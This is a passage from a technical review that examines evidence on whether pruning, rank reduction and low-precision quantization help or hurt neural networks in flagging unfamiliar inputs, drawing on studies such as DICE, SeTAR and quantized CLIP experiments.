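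The 99.7% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search for that subnetwork used unfamiliar images, which the paper describes only as "an OOD batch". If they were street numbers, the subnetwork was tested on the same kind of image it was selected to flag, and even if they weren't, it had help that the dense network didn't. *Average of Pruning* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) provides something close to a comparison in which both networks get the same help. A dense ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a set of random outlier images reached an average AUROC of 98.7% on six unfamiliar datasets. A pruned version, which also averaged its weights over training, reached 98.9%. Most of the selected subnetwork's improvement therefore probably came from the unfamiliar images and not from having fewer weights.

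The table also omits accuracy on ordinary images, so readers can't tell from it whether any of the subnetworks improved on one property by becoming a worse classifier.

In *Pros and Cons of Weight Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Koda, Zolfit and colleagues (2023) pruned pretrained networks and found, on image, text and tabular data, that weights that are useless for classification are often useful for detection. Pruning based only on classification error can therefore remove weights a detector needs without changing accuracy. The researchers recommend also measuring a weight's importance in other ways.

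Pruning helped most when the detector used the network's features instead of its logits. The detector in question measures the Mahalanobis distance from an input's features φ(x) to the nearest class average μ_c:

S(x) = −min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

Here Σ is the covariance of the features, so the distance gives more weight to differences in directions where familiar inputs vary little. Pruning also helped networks flag inputs very unlike the training data. Koda and colleagues attribute this to pruned networks relying more on global features of the input. If they are right, there is less reason to expect pruning to help with unfamiliar inputs that differ from familiar ones only in detail.

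Other methods, such as Sun and Li's *DICE* and Xu and Yang's *ITP*, remove weights to get a better detection score rather than to shrink the network.

### Can a network overfit at detection?

Cheng and colleagues offer a reason ordinary pruning might help. They tracked the AUROC of a ResNet-18 throughout training. It rose at first as the network became more accurate, then began to fall once training error approached zero, although test accuracy was still improving. Late in training, accuracy stabilized but AUROC kept jumping from one epoch to the next. A comparison between one dense and one pruned network could therefore depend on when each stopped training.

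They call the fall overfitting, and explain it with a simple model. Each input has one special feature, which averages ±1 for familiar inputs (depending on the class) and 0 for unfamiliar ones. It also has d common features, which carry a weak class signal of size η that is the same for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The best classifier adds them all up:

f(x) = x_1 + η · (x_2 + … + x_(d+1)),

and the detector accepts an input if |f(x)| is above a threshold. With η = 0.01 and noise of standard deviation 1, going from no common features to 50,000 cuts the classification error from 16% to 0.7%. But it also makes unfamiliar inputs look familiar. At a threshold of 2, the detector accepts 5% of them without the common features and 89% with them.

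This exaggerates the harm, because the common features also enlarge the output for familiar inputs, raising the share of those that pass from 16% to 95%. The same formulas give an AUROC of 63.5% with no common features, 66.6% with 10,000 and 61.3% with 50,000. So the model predicts that detection first improves and then worsens as a network uses more features, but the effect on ranking is small. Cheng and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in AUROC when they made a real network wider, while its accuracy kept improving.

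Pruning is meant to remove the weights that pick up common features. Iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) removed 20% of the remaining weights in each of nine rounds, leaving about 13%. This procedure comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a dense network contains a sparse subnetwork that can match its accuracy when trained alone. Each round resets the surviving weights to early values, so the final network has had about as much training as the dense one. Extra training is therefore unlikely to explain any gain.

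To deal with the jumps in AUROC, they also averaged the weights over the second half of training:

θ^MA_(t+1) = τ · θ^MA_t + (1 − τ) · θ_(t+1), with τ = (t − t₀)/(t − t₀ + 1).

Averaging starts at epoch t₀ = 100 out of 200. This choice of τ gives every later epoch the same weight, so the result is a plain running average. Averaging adds almost no overhead and produces a single network.

With MSP as the score, pruning alone raised ResNet-18's average AUROC on six unfamiliar datasets from 91.6% to 92.9%, and adding averaging raised it to 93.3%. For WideResNet-28-10, a wider network, the figures were 91.2%, 93.4% and 94.0%. The dense networks' AUROC varied by only 0.1 to 0.3 points between runs, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy hardly changed, at 95.0% for the dense ResNet-18 and 94.9% for the pruned and averaged one. The comparison didn't include an unpruned network with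 averaging, so it can't show the effect of averaging alone.

Detection improved over a wide range of sparsity, then declined as pruning removed weights the network needed. The choice of weights also mattered, since removing them at random made detection worse. Fine-tuning the surviving weights from their current values worked less well than resetting them.

On the much larger ImageNet, the gains nearly disappeared. Cheng and colleagues pruned a ResNet-50 to 80% sparsity in one step and averaged its weights. With MSP as the detection score, AUROC rose by between 0.3 and 0.7 points on three unfamiliar datasets.

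### Unknown requests to a chatbot

A similar idea has had mixed results on text. In *The Open-World Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for OOD Intent Classification*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied systems that sort a user's request into one of a fixed list of intents, such as reporting a lost bank card, and should flag any request that fits none of them. On two of their datasets, they left a quarter of the intents out of training to serve as unknown ones.

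One method fine-tunes a pretrained BERT and gives each weight a gate with a learned probability of being open. A penalty on open gates encourages sparsity. The method then removes the weights whose gates are probably closed, resets the others to their pretrained values and retrains them. Unlike iterative magnitude pruning (IMP), it takes only one round of pruning.

Their headline results combine the pruned network with a softmax temperature above 1, which can itself change detection. In more informative tests, they kept the score the same and changed only the network. On requests to a bank, AUROC rose from 86.1% to 89.3% with the energy score and from 88.3% to 90.3% with Mahalanobis distance. On programming questions, it rose from 90.1% to 91.4% and from 90.7% to 91.2%, respectively. AUROC improved with all five scores they tested on both datasets, but some gains were about as large as the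 variation between runs.

Pruning hardly improved detection with RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. Using the energy score, with the threshold set to accept 95% of known requests, the dense network caught 41.3% of the unknown banking requests and the pruned one 42.4%, a difference smaller than the standard deviation between runs (about 4 points). With an entropy-based score, the pruned network did very slightly worse. The one large improvement was with Mahalanobis distance on banking requests, but there the dense RoBERTa caught only 5.9% of unknown requests and had an overall accuracy of 7.8%, which suggests that the baseline had failed.

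Zhou and colleagues argue that pruning helps a network flag unfamiliar inputs because a dense network is more overconfident than the subnetwork inside it. The problem with their proof is that substituting its last step into the equation it is meant to support implies that the dense network is completely confident in every prediction.

The evidence on overconfidence is also mixed. In *Calibrating the Rigged Lottery*, Lei, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied networks that are sparse from the start of training. A ResNet-50 trained this way on CIFAR-100 became more overconfident as sparsity rose towards 95%, though its accuracy stayed close to the dense network's. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50's calibration error rose from 0.042 at 80% sparsity to 0.057 at 99%, while a smaller network's fell from 0.032 to 0.015. These results cast doubt on the idea that pruning generally reduces overconfidence. Overconfidence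 doesn't necessarily harm detection, however, because detection depends only on the order of the scores.

### Larger networks

In *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025) pruned ViT-B/16, an image classifier with 87 million weights. It is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the image in parallel. The researchers removed whole heads, which is a form of structured pruning. For ImageNet, they kept an average of eight heads per layer, which made the network only 11% smaller.

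They chose the heads in two ways. Taylor pruning applies essentially SNIP's score, averaged over the weights in a head. The other method, which they call circuit extraction, switches off one head at a time and measures the average of accuracy and AUROC on a validation set. It permanently removes the head whose absence gives the highest average, then repeats the process. Circuit extraction requires unfamiliar images, but unlike in the 2022 subnetwork experiment, the paper names their source dataset and excludes it from the final test.

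The results distinguish near unfamiliar inputs, which resemble the training classes, from far ones, such as textures. MSP was the score throughout.

| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet | Accuracy | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 80.7% | 78.0% | 90.8% | 50.3% |
| Taylor, no retraining | 66.5% | 68.1% | 86.0% | 63.1% |
| Circuit, no retraining | 73.6% | 73.8% | 89.9% | 55.8% |
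| Taylor, fine-tuned | 80.7% | 79.8% | 88.9% | 54.5% |
| Circuit, fine-tuned | 80.2% | 81.0% | 90.4% | 50.2% |

Without retraining, both methods harmed accuracy and detection, and the harm grew as they removed more heads. After fine-tuning, the Taylor-pruned network matched the dense network's accuracy and its average AUROC over near and far inputs (84.4%), so it would pass most checks an engineer might run. But it was better on near inputs and worse on far ones, and at the usual threshold it let through 4.3 percentage points more of the unfamiliar images.

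The pruned networks were also trained differently from the dense one, which had at most 20,000 steps of fine-tuning on ImageNet. The pruned networks had 120,000 more steps, with stronger image augmentation, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) and label smoothing (training targets slightly below certainty). Any of these could change MSP, and no dense network had the same extra training for comparison. However, the extra training didn't guarantee a gain. A network with a similar share of its individual weights removed ended up with an average AUROC of 82.6%, below the dense network's.

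On text, Taylor pruning without retraining reduced detection performance less than the paper's comparison table suggests. BERT's AUROC fell from 59.5% to 58.1% on near inputs and from 74.5% to 73.2% on far ones. The table makes the loss on near inputs look like 12 points because it lists the dense model's overall average, 70.2%, for both near and far inputs.

Circuit extraction could improve detection without retraining. Gabetni and colleagues removed 24 attention heads from a CLIP model, which matches images with text. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 66.1% to 64.3%, but its average detection AUROC rose from 70.8% to 76.9%. This fits Koda and colleagues' finding that detection and classification depend on different weights.

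### Using the savings for an ensemble

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks and usually detects unfamiliar inputs better than one network, but it multiplies the memory and computation needed. Pruning can reduce these requirements. Ayle and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and compared a single dense network with ensembles of five. In detecting images of street numbers as unfamiliar, the single network had an AUROC of 83% and the dense ensemble 89%. An ensemble of five networks with 80% of their neurons removed also reached 89%. Its accuracy was 88.4%, compared with 90% for the dense ensemble and 85% for the single network. The pruned ensemble used 0.42 times the memory of the single dense network but took 3.8 times as long to run.

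They found a similar benefit in Bayesian networks, which learn a range of values for each weight and average predictions over random draws from those ranges. Removing half the neurons after training cut the running time from 2.6 to 1.6 times that of an ordinary network, and AUROC on street numbers rose from 87.3% to 88.3%.

Gabetni and colleagues merged three pruned copies of ViT-B/16 into one network called Hydra Ensembles. On ImageNet, its average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs was 86.3%, compared with 85.5% for three separately trained dense networks and 84.4% for one. At 16-bit precision, it took only 7% longer to run than a single dense network, while the dense ensemble took three times as long. The dense ensemble was still more accurate, at 82.2% against 80.9%. An engineer who cares about detection may therefore do better to use the compute saved by pruning to run several pruned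 networks instead of one.

### Pruning time, sparsity or score?

When a network is pruned matters mainly because it determines whether the remaining weights can adapt. ViT-B/16 lost up to ten points of AUROC on near out-of-distribution inputs when its weights couldn't adapt, and fine-tuning recovered the loss. The exact timing seems less important among methods that let the weights adapt. Cheng and colleagues tested three methods that prune gradually during training, and all reached an AUROC between 92.1% and 93.1%, above the dense network's 91.6%. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because the CLIP model improved without any retraining.

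Sparsity, the share of weights removed, is a good guide to how pruning affects the detection of unfamiliar inputs within one experiment, but a poor guide when comparing experiments. ResNet-18 detected unfamiliar inputs better after losing 87% of its weights over nine rounds of training, while ViT-B/16 did worse after losing 11% in one step.

The choice of score affects how much pruning changes detection. With the pruned and averaged ResNet-18, FPR95 improved by 4 points with MSP but by 9 with the largest logit or nearest neighbours. The score that gains most varies between studies. Koda and colleagues saw larger gains with Mahalanobis distance than with scores based on logits, while Zhou and colleagues saw larger gains with energy than with Mahalanobis distance when they pruned BERT.

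None of the three can explain why one pruned network improves on some unfamiliar inputs and worsens on others. When Gabetni and colleagues applied Taylor pruning and fine-tuning to ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100, its average AUROC on far out-of-distribution inputs rose from 84.4% to 88.1%. The whole gain came from handwritten digits, where AUROC rose from 59.5% to 75.1%. Without them, the average would have fallen slightly, from 92.7% to 92.5%. On street numbers, AUROC fell from 92.6% to 90.4%.

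## Why can removing weights or rank improve detection?

Methods such as DICE, which remove weights specifically to improve detection, have improved it more than ordinary pruning usually does. On ImageNet, DICE cut the share of unfamiliar images that pass the usual threshold from 58% to 35%. These methods help explain why removing weights can improve detection, but they are weaker evidence that compression does, because most of them leave the network the same size and select what to remove based on detection.

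### Small contributions that add up

The logit for class c is a sum over the features h_i(x) that reach the last layer:

f_c(x) = b_c + Σ_i w_ic · h_i(x),

where w_ic is the weight from feature i to class c and b_c is a constant. Each product w_ic · h_i(x) is one feature's contribution. Sun and Li plotted these contributions for the "airplane" class of a network trained on CIFAR-10. For photographs of airplanes, only some of the features contributed much. Images of street numbers activated many of the others, by amounts that varied widely from image to image. Such contributions can add up to a high logit by accident, and the energy score then rates the image as familiar.

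In this invented example, a class has five features, and only the first two matter for training images.

| Contribution of feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of all five | Sum of 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | 4.2 | 2.8 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Unfamiliar input | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 2.0 |

If the other classes have much lower logits, negative energy is about equal to this logit. With all five features, the unfamiliar input scores slightly higher than the familiar one, so it looks more familiar. Removing the last three features lowers the unfamiliar input's score to 2.0 and doesn't change the familiar input's score.

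### DICE

DICE, which Sun and Li introduced in 2022, applies this idea to the last layer of a trained network. It first runs the training images through the network and calculates the average contribution of each weight:

V_ic = average over training images of w_ic · h_i(x).

It then keeps the weights with the k largest averages and sets the others to zero. For each new input, it recomputes the logits with the remaining weights, written f_c^DICE, and computes the energy score from them. The original last layer still makes the prediction, so accuracy doesn't change.

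Sun and Li's theoretical argument is about variance. If the contributions are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. Dropping t of them therefore reduces the variance of the logit by

Var[f_c] − Var[f_c^DICE] = σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_t².

Suppose the scores of familiar inputs average 8 with a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of about 6.4 accepts 95% of them. The scores of unfamiliar inputs average 4 and have a variance of 10. The useful features contribute 1 to that variance, and a hundred irrelevant features contribute 0.09 each. If the scores are normally distributed, 23% of unfamiliar inputs pass the threshold. If DICE removes the irrelevant features without changing either average, only about 1% pass.

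Lower variance doesn't always help. If unfamiliar scores averaged 7, above the threshold, the same reduction would raise the share that pass from 58% to 74%. Detection also depends on the distance between the average familiar and unfamiliar scores, which Sun and Li measured on a network trained on CIFAR-100. The average highest logit was 6.7 points higher for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones in the dense network, and 7.9 points higher after DICE removed 90% of the last layer's weights. In this case, the lower variance and the larger distance both helped.

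With the energy score, DICE reduced average FPR95 from 26.6% to 20.8% on CIFAR-10, from 68.5% to 49.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 58.4% to 34.8% on ImageNet. But on CIFAR-10, FPR95 rose from 39% to about 49% when the unfamiliar images were photographs of places.

On ImageNet, DICE achieved about three-quarters of the improvement it got from removing 70% of the last layer's weights by removing only 10%, which cut FPR95 to 40.3%. Removing 90% did no better than removing 10%, and removing 99% made detection worse than in the dense network. The final features of the ResNet-50 used here are never negative, so the weights with the lowest average contributions are negative. DICE probably gets much of its benefit from removing these weights, many of which may be large in magnitude.

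### Removing weights by sensitivity

A year later, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ranked weights by how much a small change in each would alter the energy score E. The sensitivity of a weight is

M_ic = average over training images of |∂E(x)/∂w_ic|.

For the last layer, this is the average of p_c(x) · |h_i(x)|, where p_c is the probability the network gives to class c. A weight is therefore sensitive if its feature tends to be active when its class has a high predicted probability.

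The method removes the weights with the lowest and highest sensitivity. The network hardly uses the least sensitive weights on training images, but unfamiliar inputs may activate them. Chen and colleagues associate the most sensitive weights with functions that change too sharply to generalize well. The method also averages the sensitivities of each feature's weights and removes whole features whose average is very low or very high.

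On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it reduced FPR95 from 58.4% to 25.9%. Removing only weights gave 34.0%, about the same as DICE, and removing only features gave 29.1%. With the transformer ViT-B/16, FPR95 fell from 32.1% to 25.2%, although it rose from 33.5% to 38.8% on texture images.

The most sensitive weights are important for classification. Removing the top 1% lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 71.6%, while removing the bottom 40% lowered it only to 75.1%. Chen and colleagues therefore also keep the original last layer for predictions.

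### Removing rank

In *SeTAR*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed singular directions instead of individual weights. They worked mainly with CLIP. In each layer of its image and text encoders, they took the matrix that widens the internal representation and tried cutting its rank by up to 40%, in steps of 5%. The search starts at the top layer and keeps a cut only if it lowers a loss on validation images. This loss rewards correct classification and penalizes matching image backgrounds, which stand in for unfamiliar inputs, to the names of familiar classes.

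SeTAR's gains were smaller than those of the two pruning methods and started from a different baseline. With a version of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) adapted to CLIP, SeTAR reduced FPR95 from 43.1% to 40.2% on ImageNet and from 37.2% to 32.5% on Pascal-VOC, a smaller set of everyday photographs. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 64.1% to 64.0%. Swin, a transformer trained only on ImageNet, improved more. Its FPR95 fell from 65.0% to 51.6% with the energy score.

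Li and colleagues also tested SeTAR on a ResNet-50, combining it with ASH, which removes the weaker activations separately for each input. Another method, ReAct, limits unusually strong activations. Neither ASH nor ReAct removes weights.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score, dense network | 58.4% | 86.2% |
| DICE | 34.8% | 90.8% |
| ReAct | 31.4% | 93.0% |
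| Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning | 25.9% | 94.2% |
| ASH (best FPR95 of three versions) | 22.7% | 95.1% |
| SeTAR with ASH | 22.4% | 95.3% |

Later methods improved on DICE considerably, but SeTAR added less than half a point to ASH. ASH, which removes no weights, also did better than either pruning method. Keeping misleading signals out of the score seems to be what matters, and removing weights is only one way to do that. Xu and Yang's ITP combines the two approaches. It first removes redundant weights for each class, then removes other weights whose contributions are unusually high for a given input.

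### Do these results support compression?

As published, none of these methods makes the network meaningfully smaller. DICE and Chen and colleagues' method change only the last layer, which in a ResNet-50 has about 2 million weights, or 8% of the network. Both methods keep the original layer for classification, so a device would have to store the full network plus a record of which weights to ignore. At 70% sparsity, discarding the original layer and classifying with the pruned one would save less than 6% of the network's weights, and with DICE it would lower accuracy from 75.2% to 73.8%. The weights that ITP removes for one input may be used for the next, so they can't be discarded.

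SeTAR replaces each matrix with another of the same shape. Storing the new matrix as two thin factors could save space, but for the 768 × 3,072 matrices in CLIP's image encoder, the search would have to remove at least about 20% of the rank. Even the maximum cut of 40% would make such a matrix only 25% smaller.

The researchers also tuned all three main methods for detection, to different degrees. Sun and Li ranked weights using only training images and chose the sparsity using images of random noise. Chen and colleagues chose their cut-offs using 50,000 real unfamiliar images from a larger version of ImageNet. They seem to have used the same familiar images for this as in the final test, which may make the results look slightly too good. SeTAR needs no unfamiliar images, but its search still selects for better separation.

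This tuning may explain part of SeTAR's gain. On Pascal-VOC, cutting random singular directions instead of the weakest ones reduced FPR95 from 37.2% to 33.6%, about three-quarters of SeTAR's full improvement. On ImageNet, the random version gave identical results to the original model, presumably because the search found no cut worth keeping.

Pruning for size would usually remove different weights than these methods do. Magnitude pruning keeps large negative weights, which DICE tends to remove first. Chen and colleagues' sensitivity measure doesn't include the weight's own size, so a large weight can have almost no sensitivity. SeTAR is closer to ordinary low-rank compression, since both remove the weakest singular directions, but SeTAR selects which layers to cut, and by how much, to improve detection.

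Sun and Li tested how much this difference matters by removing 70% of the last layer's weights in several ways, with the same energy score each time. On ImageNet, the magnitude rule reduced FPR95 from 58.4% to 52.8%, about a quarter of DICE's improvement. On CIFAR-100, it achieved nearly half of DICE's improvement. Removing weights at random raised ImageNet FPR95 to 76.3%. Removing whole features with the smallest weights raised it to 90.8% and left AUROC at 49.2%, no better than guessing.

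The magnitude result is the most direct support for compression here, because engineers prune by magnitude to make networks smaller. But it applies only to the last layer. Pruning earlier layers would also change the features, which stay fixed in all these last-layer comparisons.

### How far can lower rank move a score?

A recent theorem limits how much low-rank compression of the last layer can change a network's probabilities. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Low-Rank Compression of Pretrained Models via Randomized Subspace Iteration*, considers replacing the weight matrix W with an approximation W̃. If no feature vector is longer than R, then no class probability changes by more than

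½ · R · ‖W − W̃‖₂.

The last factor is the spectral norm, the most the error matrix can stretch a vector of length one. The bound holds because no logit can change by more than R times this norm, and softmax changes each probability by at most half the largest change in any logit. If W̃ keeps the k largest singular values, the norm equals the largest singular value it discards, σ_(k+1).

For example, if R is 10 and the first discarded singular value is 0.02, no probability can change by more than 0.1. An input with an MSP of 0.95 will still score at least 0.85, and the order of a familiar and an unfamiliar input can reverse only if their scores were within 0.2 of each other. The first step of the proof also limits the change in energy, which is at most 0.2 here.

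The theorem covers compression that saves space, because two small layers replace one large one. It limits improvements as well as harm, but doesn't predict which will happen. R also has to cover unfamiliar inputs, whose features may be longer than any in the training data. The limit is probably often loose. Pourkamali-Anaraki found that the singular values in one large layer of VGG19, an older image classifier, fell quickly at first and then much more slowly, so the first discarded value may still be large after a moderate cut.

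Other recent evidence on rank concerns robustness to drift, not detection. In *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026) ran 1,232 interventions on 22 language models. They kept only the strongest r directions in each model's features and measured the gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. With r = 64, the gap was 24% smaller than without truncation, and the models kept 87.5% of their ordinary accuracy.

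A smaller accuracy gap doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy on shifted data. Suppose a model gets 80% on ordinary data and 50% on shifted data. If compression keeps 87.5% of its ordinary accuracy, that accuracy falls to 70%. If compression also shrinks the 30-point gap by 24%, to 22.8 points, accuracy on shifted data falls to 47.2%. With these proportions, accuracy on shifted data would rise only if the original model's accuracy there were less than about 48% of its accuracy on ordinary data.

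A related test on 13 language models suggests that the gap between accuracy on ordinary and shifted data narrows mostly because ordinary accuracy falls. Bae and colleagues truncated the features of layers that their method had identified as fragile. Accuracy on shifted data rose by 0.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary accuracy fell by 30.8 points. The researchers acknowledge that their interventions don't separate a narrower gap from lower ordinary accuracy. The rank-64 intervention truncates features but leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't compress the model.

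They also tried DICE and SeTAR on language models under drift. DICE narrowed the gap by an average of 22 points in four BERT-type models but left it exactly unchanged in all six GPT-type models, which may mean that it had no effect on their outputs. SeTAR narrowed the gap by an average of 5.5 points in the BERT-type models, but only because of one model. The gap grew in the other three.

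## Does lower numerical precision change how well a network flags unfamiliar inputs?

Quantizing a finished network to 4 bits can harm detection considerably, and the network's accuracy doesn't reliably show how much. In one study, it lowered the AUPR-out of small image classifiers by 9 to 19 points. Yet a much larger study found that quantized networks can flag unfamiliar inputs better than the originals. Much of the disagreement comes from how far each team lowered the precision, whether they trained the network afterwards, and which quantized networks they included in the results.

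### Small vision transformers at 4 bits

Kuang and Wong (2026), in *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection*, compared small vision transformers with the same architecture but different training. Some were trained only on ImageNet-1k, the usual thousand-class photograph set, while others were first trained on ImageNet-22k, a much larger collection. They quantized the models with RepQ-ViT, a post-training method made for vision transformers, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

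| ImageNet accuracy (%) | Full precision | W8A8 | W6A6 | W4A8 | W8A4 | W4A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3, ImageNet-22k | 82.7 | 82.6 | 81.4 | 73.5 | 76.3 | 65.3 |
| DeiT3, ImageNet-1k | 81.3 | 81.2 | 80.1 | 74.8 | 74.1 | 66.9 |
| ViT, ImageNet-22k | 81.3 | 81.2 | 80.3 | 75.5 | 73.2 | 64.8 |
| DeiT, ImageNet-1k | 79.8 | 79.7 | 78.8 | 74.8 | 73.4 | 67.9 |

The models lost almost nothing at 8 bits, but with 4-bit weights and activations they lost between 11.9 and 17.4 points. The DeiT3 model that had been the most accurate of the four dropped to third.

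Kuang and Wong tested detection with the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on six sets of unfamiliar images, including textures, scenes and wildlife. They compared the two DeiT3 models with each other, and the ViT in the table with a ViT trained only on ImageNet-1k. Going from full precision to 4 bits lowered AUPR-out, averaged over five of the six sets, by 19.2 points for the DeiT3 pretrained on ImageNet-22k and by 12.0 for the other DeiT3. The drop was also larger for the ViT with the larger pretraining set, at 15.0 points compared with 9.5 for the other ViT.

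At full precision, the DeiT3 model pretrained on ImageNet-22k was 1.4 points more accurate than the other DeiT3 model but 3.3 points worse at detection. At 4 bits, it was only 1.6 points less accurate but 10.5 points worse at detection, so comparing the 4-bit models on accuracy alone would miss the much larger gap in detection.

The quality of the predicted probabilities would also have been a misleading guide to detection. Kuang and Wong measured it with the negative log-likelihood, which penalizes a model for giving the right class a low probability. At 4 bits, the DeiT3 trained only on ImageNet-1k had the worst score of the four models in the table (1.93, against 1.66 for the other DeiT3), but it detected unfamiliar inputs better than the other DeiT3.

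Kuang and Wong conclude that large-scale pretraining may make detection less robust to low precision. The ViT models are better evidence for this than the DeiT3 models, because the ViT models' training differed only in the data and total training time, while the DeiT3 models also differed in image augmentation. The DeiT3 model trained only on ImageNet-1k learned from randomly cropped and blended photographs for 400 epochs, while the other had 90 epochs of pretraining and 50 of fine-tuning without those two augmentations. Kuang and Wong suggest that augmentation leads a network to a flatter region of the loss, where small changes in the weights do less damage.

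A model that loses more detection performance at lower precision can still be the better choice. The ViT pretrained on ImageNet-22k led its counterpart on AUPR-out by 7.6 points before quantization and by 2.1 points at 4 bits.

Outliers may explain why detection can suffer at 4 bits. Vision transformers split an image into patches, and a few patches can acquire very large internal values, or activations. If most activations lie between −1 and 1 but one is 30, a 4-bit quantizer that covers the whole range has 16 levels about 2.1 apart, so every ordinary value rounds to zero. With 8 bits, the levels are 0.12 apart, and about 17 of them fall within the ordinary range. RepQ-ViT is designed to handle uneven activations better than this simple quantizer, but Kuang and Wong suspect that something similar happened to the DeiT3 pretrained on ImageNet-22k, with the outliers preserved at 4 bits and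 finer local information lost. That model's attention maps, which show which patches influence the output, looked stable at 4 bits. In the other DeiT3, the outliers moved around the image, yet detection suffered less. Stable attention maps are therefore not good evidence that detection has been preserved.

### Why accuracy can hide changes in the scores

A small error in the logits changes a classifier's answer only if two classes were close. Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026), in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, use a simple condition for this. If quantization changes no logit by more than ε, the top class is certain to stay on top only when

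f_(1) − f_(2) ≥ 2ε,

where f_(1) and f_(2) are the two highest logits. The top logit can fall by ε while the next one rises by ε, so a lead of 2ε is enough.

Training a classifier raises the correct class's score relative to all the others, so for most inputs the top class leads by a wide margin. Training a search model compares each correct document with only a sample of wrong ones, and many documents end up with nearly equal scores. When the researchers rounded the weights of the same image models to 4 bits and used them for both tasks, the predicted class changed for 3% to 6% of images, but the top search result changed for 42% to 46% of queries. Even among classifiers that kept their accuracy, the set of top five classes stayed the same for only 28% to 47% of inputs.

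The study didn't test out-of-distribution detection, but its reasoning also applies to the energy score. As with low-rank compression, that score changes by at most ε at T = 1. With ε = 0.5, an image whose highest logits are 9 and 4 keeps its label, but a familiar image with a negative energy of 8.6 and an unfamiliar one at 8.0 could switch order. Ordinary training separates the class logits within each image but doesn't compare familiar images with unfamiliar ones, so many pairs may be this close.

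The size of ε can also exaggerate the danger, because part of the error may be a uniform shift, which leaves the order intact.

### Quantized vision-language models

Bouguerra and colleagues got a more favourable result with CLIP and similar models. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with those of a text description of each class, so it needs no training on those classes. The first version of the study, *Can Less Precise Be More Reliable?*, included 4,560 evaluations of CLIP models, and the revised version covers ten vision-language models, 16 quantization methods and more than 700,000 evaluation runs.

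The researchers quantized only the image encoder, since a device can compute the text features once and store them. They tried post-training quantization (PTQ) and quantization-aware training (QAT). The lightest form of QAT took 100 training steps on 100 batches of captioned photographs, reusing a small number of images. They simulated all the quantization by rounding each number and then calculating in full precision. Actual 8-bit arithmetic gave no speed benefit on the hardware of the time. With a real 8-bit library, one CLIP model took 81 milliseconds per batch instead of 20.

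Besides MSP and energy, they used scores designed for models like CLIP. One is the highest similarity between the image and any class name. Others compare the image with negative prompts, such as "a photo of something", that don't describe any particular familiar class.

The main finding is that quantization can improve accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar images at the same time, but it doesn't always do so. In the first version, QAT badly damaged detection with MSP and energy for a model pretrained on LAION, an open collection of web images with captions. It did much less damage to detection with scores based on similarity to text. Bouguerra and colleagues infer that quantization distorted the size of the logits but preserved most of the information in the features.

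Their detailed results for PTQ are much less favourable. The table below shows the AUROC averaged over four sets of unfamiliar images (textures, wildlife and two collections of scenes), with ImageNet as the familiar set. WIT is the dataset OpenAI used to train the original CLIP. Each arrow goes from the full-precision score to the plain PTQ score.

| CLIP image encoder | Pretraining data | MSP | Energy | Generic negative prompts |
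|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | WIT | 73.9 → 73.1 | 75.2 → 73.2 | 81.3 → 79.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION | 67.8 → 61.9 | 77.7 → 75.1 | 76.1 → 74.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | WIT | 75.8 → 59.0 | 75.6 → 58.5 | 86.0 → 70.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION | 68.9 → 61.6 | 80.8 → 74.4 | 80.8 → 71.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | WIT | 79.5 → 70.1 | 72.9 → 70.2 | 86.4 → 77.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION | 71.9 → 71.6 | 82.7 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 84.1 |

Only one of the 18 averages rose, by a negligible amount. The ViT-B/16 pretrained on WIT lost about 16 points or more with every score, so text-based scores don't protect a model whose features are badly damaged. SmoothQuant, a more careful method, reduced that model's loss with MSP from 17 points to 12. The LAION version of ViT-L/14 was almost unaffected.

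The measured effect also depends on the metric. When the WIT version of ViT-L/14 was tested on telling ImageNet images from wildlife photographs using MSP, PTQ lowered the AUROC from 77.3% to 68.9%. But the share of unfamiliar images that passed the usual threshold (FPR95) also fell, from 83.3% to 77.6%, which is an improvement. Detection at that threshold was poor both before and after PTQ, and reporting only one of the two metrics would give the wrong impression.

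### Calibration and logit-scale tuning

Quantization's effect on calibration depended on how confident the model was beforehand. Models pretrained on WIT tended to be underconfident, and basic quantization-aware training reduced their average calibration error by 15%. Models pretrained on LAION tended to be overconfident, and the same methods worsened their calibration, even in runs that kept their accuracy.

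Bouguerra and colleagues attribute this to QAT's tendency to lower very high confidences and raise low ones, whether or not the model is right. This helps or harms calibration depending on the initial confidences.

Their remedy is to adjust the logit scale after quantization. CLIP multiplies each similarity between image and text by a scale s before applying softmax:

f_i = s · cos(image, text_i).

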